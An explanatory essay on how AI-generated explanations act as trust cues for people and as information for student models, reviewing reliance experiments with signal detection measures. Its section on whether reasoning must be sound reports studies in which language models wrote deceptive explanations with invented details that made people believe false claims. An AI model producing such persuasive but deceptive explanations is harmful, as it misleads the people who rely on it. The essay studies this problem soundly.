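# Explanations as Trust Cues for People and as Information for Student Models

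## Two kinds of recipient for the same explanation

AI systems seldom give only an answer. A chatbot that answers a factual question usually adds a paragraph of reasons, and a program that classifies film reviews as favourable or hostile may highlight the words that count towards its verdict. Researchers call this supporting material an explanation, whether or not it shows how the system actually reached its answer. The obvious recipient is a person who has to decide whether to accept the answer, but researchers also give explanations to other AI models and grade the explanations by what those models then do. A person and a model may use the same text quite differently.

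*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from an invented AI system named Theta. One question was whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench. In one version, Theta answered the Moon. It explained that twelve astronauts walked there during the Apollo missions, while fewer than 20 people had reached the deepest part of the trench, including Jacques Piccard and Don Walsh in 1960 and James Cameron in 2012. The answer is wrong because more than 20 people have made the dive, and the reasoning would be bad even if the figures were right, because "fewer than 20" does not mean fewer than twelve. But the prose is smooth and the names are real, so a reader who does not know the figures can easily accept the answer.

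The same question, answer and reasons can also be given to a student model, which trains on the outputs and explanations of another system, its teacher, and is then tested on new cases without explanations. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) proposed this setup in *Evaluating Explanations* as a way to grade explanations automatically. The student tries to predict the teacher's answers to the new cases, and its simulation accuracy is the share it predicts correctly. The student is scored against Theta's output rather than the truth, so it doesn't matter that the Moon is the wrong answer. The explanation scores well if the reasons help the student predict Theta's answers to unseen questions.

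### The claim and its two parts

The contrast suggests the criticism that scores based on a student model miss a harm explanations do to people. According to this criticism, people treat the presence of an explanation as a reason to defer, whereas a student model does not. The explanation therefore works as a trust cue for people, making them readier to accept an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

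The claim about people is empirical, and the evidence for it is more mixed than the criticism implies. Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports no detectable difference between the effects of explanations on following right and wrong advice. But *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions with explained advice and found no clear overall pattern.

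The part about student models is true largely because of how they are trained and tested. During training, the student learns to match every teacher output, right or wrong, so an explanation cannot make it defer more. During the test, it receives no teacher answers or explanations, so its immunity to being swayed reflects the lack of any opportunity to defer rather than scepticism.

This also limits the charge that the score "misses the harm" to explanations that both inform and persuade. A student-based score gives these full credit for the information, with no deduction for the persuasion. A persuasive text with no information should do badly with a student. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of a university admissions committee that explains each rejection by saying it received far too many applications. An applicant who studies a hundred such letters learns nothing about how the committee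 chooses.

### Reliance, and when it is appropriate

Trust is an attitude that people can report on a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, namely whether they follow the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that the two don't always match. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, or rate it highly just because it tends to agree with them. Whether someone was right to rely on the AI depends on whether its advice was correct.

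| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The person who answered "the Moon" is in the lower left cell.

Filling in the table from an experiment is not straightforward, because a person whose answer matches the AI's may have reached it alone, which makes the match overlap rather than influence. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review asked people for their own answer first, then showed them the advice and let them revise. Kim and colleagues did not take a first answer. They measured plain agreement, using questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly.

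A deeper problem with counting cells is that it can credit a user who has exercised no judgement. If a system is right nine times in ten and a user accepts everything it produces, nine-tenths of that user's decisions fall in an "appropriate" cell. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related contradiction in published experiments. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes by cell, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

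Guo and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They would reserve "overreliance" for following the AI too often overall. The case-by-case meaning in the table is still the common one, but their distinction is the right one for asking how an explanation affected someone.

### Discriminability and the decision criterion

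Signal detection theory provides a standard way to distinguish between a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and their readiness to accept answers in general. It assumes that each answer seems convincing to some degree. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong answers are more convincing than some right ones. The decision criterion is how convincing an answer must be for the person to accept it, and discriminability is how far apart right and wrong answers are, on average, in how convincing they seem.

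Both can be estimated from two observable rates. Accepting a right answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and larger values mean they can tell them apart better. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting answers, a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them, and a c of zero means they lean neither way.

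The distinction matters because most everyday measures combine the two. Stanislaw and Todorov mention research on juries in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. The conviction rate alone could not have shown which of the two had changed.

An invented example shows how explanations might act as trust cues or as information. A person checks 200 answers to yes-or-no questions, 100 right and 100 wrong. In one round the person sees only the answers, in another the answers come with reasons that merely sound good, and in a third they come with reasons that expose the errors.

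| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 69 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 138 of 200 |
| **Reasons that sound good** | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 134 of 200 |
| **Reasons that expose errors** | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 168 of 200 |

With no explanation, the two z values are about 0.5 and −0.5, which differ by 1 and average zero. With the reasons that sound good, they become 1 and 0. The difference is still 1 and only the criterion has moved, so these reasons are a pure trust cue. The person accepts 19 more wrong answers than before but also 15 more right ones, so the total of correct decisions falls by only four, and an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would notice very little. With the reasons that expose errors, the z values are 1 and −1, so discriminability has doubled.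 The person accepts the same number of right answers with both kinds of reasons, so the two kinds differ only in how many wrong answers the person accepts.

A lower criterion can sometimes help, though. Suppose the system is right 80 times in 100 and the acceptance rates stay the same. The person with no explanation now makes 69 correct decisions in 100, and the person given reasons that merely sound good makes 77, despite being no better at spotting errors. (Someone who accepted everything unread would make 80.) The latter rejects 12 fewer right answers and accepts about four more wrong ones, which is better overall unless a wrong acceptance does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Similarly, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and the stakes vary from task to task.

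People can also be too reluctant to follow advice. In the ten sets of data on unexplained advice that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, but people who disagreed with correct advice switched to it in only 34 per cent of cases. When the advice was wrong and their own answer was correct, they kept their answer in 80 per cent of cases. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means that people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice and were markedly reluctant to follow either. A trust cue might well improve results for people like these, but only if the system happened to be good.

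Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both groups of answers follow normal curves with equal spread. Equal spread is often doubtful, and researchers cannot test for it with simple accept-or-reject data. Small samples are also a problem. In the experiment with Theta, each person saw one right and one wrong answer of every type, so each person's rates for a type could only be 0 or 1, where z is infinite. Researchers can pool such data across people, but this is safe only when the people have similar criteria and discriminability.

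### A model that learns and a model that decides

Discussions of "model-based" scores for explanations often conflate two very different arrangements. In one, a student model learns from explanations and is then tested without them. In the other, a model stands in for a human participant and reads the explanation while deciding. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the second arrangement in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation, and asked them to judge the answer.

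A model standing in for a person accepts or rejects, so its hit rate, false-alarm rate, discriminability (d′) and criterion (c) can be measured just as a person's can. In this experiment, the stand-ins showed deference, because plausible explanations lowered their average criterion with no clear change in average discriminability. Whatever protects a student model from trust cues therefore doesn't protect models in general.

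The student is deliberately tested without explanations. Earlier proposals let the recipient see the explanation at test time as well, and Pruthi and colleagues objected that an explanation can then leak the answer. A system could highlight the first word of a text whenever its output was "negative" and the second word whenever it was "positive", and any recipient who noticed the pattern would predict the output perfectly without understanding anything. Withholding the explanation prevents this, which makes the student a cleaner measure of information. But it also removes the only point at which an explanation could have swayed the recipient, so the test can't measure persuasion.

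Language models used as stand-ins for people can be swayed, but not necessarily by the same things that sway people. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared language models with human data on reliance and concluded that their audit did not establish the models as valid substitutes.

Researchers use models anyway, mainly because people are slow and expensive. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a growing body of work that simulates participants with language models to avoid the cost of human studies. Student models can also be trained on more examples than people can. Pruthi and colleagues could train theirs on thousands, whereas an earlier study gave each human student 16 or 32, too few to distinguish most of the explanation methods it compared.

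Stand-ins are also much cheaper than human participants. Kim and colleagues paid 320 people $3.75 each for 2,464 usable judgements, or about 50 cents per judgement. Cai and colleagues' benchmark has 21,470 items, so running all 14 models on it once produces about 300,000 judgements. At the same rate, collecting that many from people would cost about $150,000. Training a system to write better explanations would add to the cost, because each new attempt has to be judged.

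## Why the mere presence of an explanation can win a person's trust

If explanations act on people as trust cues, an explanation with no relevant information might work about as well as a real one. Psychologists were already testing this idea in the 1970s, using requests between people. They gave some people a placebic explanation, which is worded like a reason but carries no relevant information, and gave others no reason. If the placebic explanation gets a better response, its form must be responsible, since it has no relevant content.

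### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people at a photocopier in the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. An experimenter waited until someone had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay, then asked to go first. One group heard only "Excuse me, I have 5 (or 20) pages. May I use the xerox machine?" A second group heard the same request followed by "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing, as people rarely want a photocopier for anything else. A third group heard the request followed by "because I'm in a rush", which is a real reason. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

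| People who agreed | No reason | "I have to make copies" | "I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| **Large favour** | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They thought people handle routine requests by following a script, in which they agree to a small favour if given any reason at all. When asked for a bigger favour, people start to consider the reason's content, and an empty reason stops working. This fits the broader view that people weigh the effort of checking something against what they stand to lose.

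Popular accounts tend to report the result for small favours and leave out the one for large favours. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost any statement in the general form of an explanation, but 19 of the 25 people who heard the empty reason with a large request refused. Even the result for small favours is weak evidence, because the whole effect of the empty reason is a difference of five people. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, put that effect at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The claim that empty reasons work for small favours and fail for large ones rests on a difference of 33 points between the two effects, with a standard error of 19, which is compatible with no difference. With both sizes of favour pooled, 37.5 per cent of people agreed without a reason, 50 per cent with the empty one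 and 62.5 per cent with the real one, so the empty reason raised agreement half as much as the real one.

In *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) repeated the photocopier requests with reasons of different quality. Among 82 people, fewer complied when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". If any reason triggered compliance automatically, both should have worked equally well. In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons like not wanting to wait also did worse than the requests Langer and colleagues had used in 1978, and neither study reproduced their result.

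Folkes's studies are strong evidence that people pay attention to the content of a reason, but weaker evidence on whether an empty reason works better than none, because a selfish reason gives the listener grounds to refuse and so isn't empty. The wording and conditions also differed from those in the original study. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the one people usually cite them for.

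In *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, Benassi and colleagues (1993) reproduced the pattern of compliance but found signs of thought in situations that should have encouraged mindlessness. They argued that compliance is a poor measure of whether people are thinking. A person might notice that the reason is empty and still let a polite stranger with five pages go first.

This experiment also differs from getting advice from an AI, because someone who gives up their place at a photocopier is granting a favour, not accepting a claim as true. The experiment can't show overreliance, because it has no right or wrong answers.

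### Empty and invented reasons from an AI

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations on a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations. Their laboratory study had thirty participants in three groups, which received no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of self-reported trust. Eiband and colleagues were suitably cautious, writing that placebic explanations "may" have this effect. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference between the two kinds of explanation.

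*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises several later studies, which disagree. Bingjie Liu found that placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust when people believed the explanation came from a human, but not when they believed it came from a machine. Lee and colleagues found that placebic explanations made human moderators of online content seem less biased, but not AI moderators. By contrast, Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. Liu's and Lee's results suggest that an empty reason may work partly as a courtesy, which people appreciate from a person but not from a program. If so, the photocopier study is a poor guide to how people respond to explanations from software.

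In an experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, 189 participants chose the age at which someone should claim US Social Security payments to collect the most over a lifetime, a task that almost none of them knew. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age after answering. One group saw nothing more. Another also read a placebic explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". A third read what the researchers call an actionable explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then did ten new cases without explanations.

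In the new cases, people who had read actionable explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 for the placebic group and 2.9 for the group with no explanations. The placebic explanations taught people nothing and left them no more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations. People liked the AI helper about equally whether its explanations were placebic or actionable, but the group without explanations never rated it, so we can't tell from these ratings whether having an explanation made people like the helper more.

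The experiment measured satisfaction and learning, but not trust or reliance, because participants saw the correct answer each time and had no doubtful advice to accept or reject. In that respect it resembles the student-model test, with people in place of the student model.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, measured behaviour and stated trust in the same experiment. They asked 80 people to judge whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last, using the lyrics and 20 seconds of audio. Everyone then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, and half of the participants also saw its reasons. There was no AI. The researchers made half of the predictions correct, picked a line from each song at random, and had ChatGPT write a justification as if that line had determined the prediction. They call such texts bogus explanations, meaning that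 they sound plausible but have no connection with how the prediction was made. Unlike placebic explanations, they make claims about the specific case.

The bogus explanations made no detectable difference. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 8 per cent of the time, with or without explanations. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who did not. Median stated trust was higher with explanations (−0.22) than without (−0.55) on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 people answered the trust questions.

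This is a weak test, because people who hardly ever switch their answers leave little room for an explanation to change anything. The groups also differed by chance before any explanation appeared. The people who later saw explanations had judged 70 per cent of the songs correctly on their own, and the others 63 per cent. Still, the experiment shows why a trust questionnaire can't replace a measure of reliance. Most of those who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible, but few of them changed an answer as a result. Nobody remarked that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no access to.

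### How explaining might lead to deference

Compliance and switching show what people did, but not why. Researchers have proposed several steps through which an explanation could lead people to defer, and testing them requires evidence about attitudes as well as behaviour.

One proposal is that people read explaining as a sign of competence. A user who can't inspect a system has to judge it by what it shows, and a system that gives reasons seems to have reached its answer by skill rather than luck. Another is that fluent or long text gives an impression of care and knowledge, whatever it contains. A third is that an explanation can make the AI look like the one who decided, because it identifies what produced the decision. People who feel less responsible for the outcome have less reason to check it, much as people put in less effort when they share a task with a group.

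Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested the competence and responsibility accounts together. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had set up to be right half the time. About half of the participants also saw how features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate. On average, participants made about one harmful switch each, meaning that they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice. After the twelve cars, they rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

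The researchers then fitted a statistical model that links these ratings to the harmful switches. Among people with the same views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.26). But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to rate it more competent (0.80) and more responsible (0.66), and both of those ratings were associated with more harmful switches (0.27 and 0.33). Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives 0.21 through competence and 0.22 through responsibility. Together these outweigh the direct association of −0.26, leaving a net association of 0.17 between perceived transparency and harmful switches. The net association with helpful switches, from a wrong answer to right advice, was also 0.17. Both positive associations are what one would expect if people had lowered their decision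 criterion.

This is the most direct evidence for the two accounts, but it has a serious weakness. The routes begin with how transparent people found the AI, which the researchers did not assign at random. They randomly assigned only the explanations, which raised perceived transparency somewhat (0.19) but had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches and about 0.10 with competence and responsibility. In a sample of 200, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so random assignment gives no clear sign that explanations changed any of the three.

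Another problem is that people rated the AI after they had made their twelve decisions. Someone who has just followed its advice several times may call it competent in order to make sense of having done so. The experiment shows that people who trust the AI's competence and hold it responsible are also the people who follow its mistakes, but not whether an explanation leads them to see the AI that way.

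The fluency and length account has even less support, and some evidence goes against the part about length. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared long and short explanations from programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs and goals. In his running example, a robot takes its own staff card to fetch coffee. The full explanation for this choice lists six factors. The contrastive explanation, which answers why the robot took its own card rather than a colleague's, lists two. In an experiment with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, people who read the shorter, contrastive explanations reported more trust in both systems than people who read the full ones.

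### Explanations that lower trust

Winikoff's experiment also had a group that received no explanations. Across the 104 people he analysed, neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than none. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less inclined to believe the system had done the right thing than people who read nothing. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complicated explanations put people off. These are all self-reports, but he also mentions an earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Kaptein and colleagues suggested that people may have been reading things they already knew.

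Stated trust and behaviour can even move in opposite directions. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) analysed data from 286 participants who sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted them again while seeing a classifier's labels. The classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Some groups saw the four words that had most influenced each label highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. The researchers measured how often people changed a correct answer to match the classifier's mistake, as a share of their chances to do so.

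| | Stated trust, 97% accurate | Mistakes followed, 97% accurate | Stated trust, 76% accurate | Mistakes followed, 76% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No highlights** | 3.0 | 6% | 2.6 | 11% |
| **Random words** | 2.7 | 17% | 2.2 | 13% |
| **Influential words** | 2.7 | 36% | 2.6 | 12% |

With the most accurate classifier, real highlights lowered stated trust but made people far more likely to follow its mistakes. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that explanations made people warier. But Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable. The most accurate classifier was right 97 per cent of the time, so each person saw at most one mistake in 15 tweets, and each condition had only about 30 people. With the 76 per cent classifier, which made three or four mistakes per person, the highlights had almost no effect on how often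 people followed the mistakes.

The random highlights are the closest thing in this experiment to a placebic explanation, since they look like reasons but carry almost no information about the verdict. They lowered stated trust in both classifiers, which would not have happened if looking like an explanation were enough to win trust. People may well have noticed that the highlighted words made no sense as reasons.

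### Whether the reasoning has to be sound

If people responded only to the form of an explanation, bad reasoning would persuade them as well as good reasoning. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI Systems*. In their study, 1,192 people each rated 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each statement true or false, and was wrong about half the time. Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each label, written by the language model GPT-3. All participants could then revise their ratings.

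A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation made the wrong advice considerably more harmful, raising belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in the true ones by a further 0.72. But these explanations were full of content, much of it invented. One supported a fictitious Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities. Readers taken in by such details are responding to what the explanation claims, and the experiment had no group given placebic explanations, so it could not separate this response from the effect of having an explanation at all.

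Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Differences in length or reading level probably don't explain this, since the two sets of explanations were similar in both. People who start out leaning toward the right answer may simply have more room to change their ratings when the AI contradicts the truth. The trivia results call for extra caution because at least one item has its answer backwards. The researchers treat the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but black boxes are orange.

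The researchers separately checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning the AI's verdict would follow if the explanation were true. The bus tour seems to fail this test, since a real tour wouldn't show that the event was real. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (a coefficient of −0.35). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. People therefore noticed bad logic some of the time, when it supported something false, which is evidence that they weren't responding to form alone.

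An explanation's content also matters when the advice is right. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students logic puzzles with answers and explanations from a simulated ChatGPT. In one puzzle, the correct answer was to discard "flowers" because the remaining words were all names of flowers, but the explanation said they were names of colours. Students did worse when correct answers came with misleading explanations than when they came with sound ones, though their confidence didn't differ significantly. Students who cared only about having an explanation should have accepted both kinds equally. However, the two kinds accompanied different puzzles, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty.

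### How much presence alone can explain

The evidence that an empty explanation increases reliance merely by being present is weak. Pias and colleagues' result is the clearest support from a study of AI. Eiband and colleagues' result also supports the claim, but it concerns stated trust in a very small sample, and the photocopier result concerns favours between strangers. Other studies found that empty reasons helped human decision-makers but not machines, that they left satisfaction unchanged, and that random highlights lowered trust.

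Even an explanation full of specific, plausible claims can act as a trust cue when the reader has no way to check them. The false answer about the Mariana Trench was persuasive because it included names and dates. The weakness of the photocopier result therefore doesn't show that explanations are safe, and removing empty phrases from them wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

A good test of whether the mere presence of an explanation wins trust would give people right and wrong advice with no explanation, a placebic (empty) one or a real one, and record which advice they followed. It would also have to be much larger than most experiments so far. Suppose people follow wrong advice 50 per cent of the time without an explanation and 60 per cent of the time with a placebic one. An experimenter would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference,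 if each person made one decision.

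## Whether explanations raise reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones

Most AI explanations have real content, so their effect on reliance matters more in practice than the effect of empty ones. To measure it, researchers have to count the cases in which the AI was right separately from those in which it was wrong. If an explanation makes people follow both correct and incorrect advice more often, it is working at least partly as a trust cue.

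In 2021, Bansal and colleagues studied whether a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The usual hope had been that readers would notice bad reasons and reject the answer. Later researchers have also compared reliance on right and wrong answers, using explanations written by language models.

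### Explanations and sources from a chatbot

Kim and colleagues decided what to test by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. People's reliance on an answer seemed to be affected by the explanation, any contradictions within it, and links to sources. They then ran the larger experiment with the invented system Theta and analysed the answers of 308 people.

Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Theta was right on four and wrong on four. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation, one with three links, and one with both. Nobody learned how accurate Theta was. Kim and colleagues produced the explanations for right and wrong answers in the same way, by telling ChatGPT, truthfully or not, that the answer was correct and asking it why.

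| | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| **With explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| **With sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| **With both** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The values of d′ and c are approximate because they pool everyone's answers. A d′ below zero means that people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because the study used questions that most people in the pilot had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what people already believed.

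Averaged over the conditions with and without links, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 70.3 to 79.1 per cent, and with wrong answers from 73.2 to 79.9 per cent. Discriminability stayed close to zero while the criterion fell from about −0.6 to −0.8, meaning that people agreed more readily but were still barely able to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is close to what a pure trust cue would produce. The rise for wrong answers is 6.7 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the conditions without links, the rise is only 4.6 points, which would not be convincing by itself.

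People's ratings fit this reading. When Theta gave an explanation but no links, people rated how well it justified its answer at 5.52 on a seven-point scale if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation or links, 71 per cent wanted to ask one about a right answer and 65 per cent about a wrong one. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28 per cent.

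Some of the effect may come from suspicion of answers without explanations. In the closing questionnaire, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said that the lack of an explanation made the answer "too hard to trust". Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so a one-line answer looks odd. An experiment with only these two conditions can't show how much of the effect comes from explanations raising reliance and how much from missing explanations lowering it.

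Links to sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers from 72.7 to 76.6 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 80.5 to 72.6 per cent, averaged over the conditions with and without explanations. d′ rose from about −0.3 to 0.1, and the criterion barely changed. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have clicked more. Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent, which undid most of the links' benefit on those answers.

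Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3 per cent of those with a consistent one. This suggests that at least some people read the explanations closely enough to notice the contradictions. But the contradictions arose by accident, and the three questions they appeared in may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

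### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran a larger experiment in which mistakes would matter more. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone judged each image both with and without help from an AI, which was right about ten of the twelve. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

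The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of help. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. A second also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction, and a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis. The fourth read a plain-prose explanation of the prediction, written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

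| | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction alone** | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| **Heat map** | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| **Similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| **Language-model explanation** | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The four kinds of help come in the same order in every column, so those that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, people who were correct when the AI was right, or incorrect when it was wrong, had agreed with it. The figures therefore directly measure reliance. The language model's explanations increased agreement over the prediction alone by 4.8 points when the AI was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong.

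Those extra points are less certain than the general tendency to defer. Each person saw only two wrong predictions. In the researchers' statistical model, the loss from wrong predictions was 4.8 points larger with the explanation than with the prediction alone, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 9.3. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompt may have given GPT-4V a confident tone, so a more hesitant explanation might have swayed people less.

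GPT-4V's explanations seldom contained anything made up. In one case the AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is one of the signs of melanoma doctors look for, but harmless moles can have it too. A lay reader who checks the explanation against the photograph will see that the two halves don't match and may feel reassured, even though this doesn't show that the asymmetry is a good reason to diagnose melanoma.

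Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people did 11.7 points better with the language model's text than with a heat map, and 9.2 points better than with similar images. They seem to have followed the text without much regard to its quality. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News report on the published study, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A remark like "the border is irregular" fits many moles and is hard to contradict. This somewhat supports the idea that empty reasons can persuade, although a vague explanation still has some content.

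### What the average gain leaves out

A hospital or a company testing this system would probably look at overall accuracy, and would conclude that the explanations were the best of the four kinds of help. The figures for right and wrong predictions show where that result comes from. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the average gains in percentage points are:

With the explanation: 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*)

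With the prediction alone: 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*)

With ten of twelve predictions right, these come to about 7.7 and 4.7, which match the reported averages apart from rounding. If 100 people judged 12 images each, the explanation would add 48 correct decisions on the 1,000 occasions when the AI is right and 13 mistakes on the 200 occasions when it is wrong, compared with the prediction alone. The average reflects only the net gain of 35 correct decisions. The explanation would be worse overall if each added mistake did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each added correct decision did good. That could well be the case if the mistakes were missed melanomas, but the totals don't show how many were.

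The two formulas give the same result when 4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*), which means the AI is right about 58 per cent of the time. Below that accuracy, the explanation does worse than the prediction alone.

| AI accuracy | Gain with explanation | Gain with prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | +10.0 | +6.3 |
| **83%** | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| **70%** | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| **60%** | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| **50%** | −3.9 | −3.0 |

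A prediction alone stops helping people when the AI's accuracy falls to about 63 per cent, and a prediction with an explanation stops helping at about 61. At 58 per cent, people would therefore do better with no AI. On these figures, a test of average accuracy would favour the explanation whenever the AI was worth using, however many new mistakes the explanation caused.

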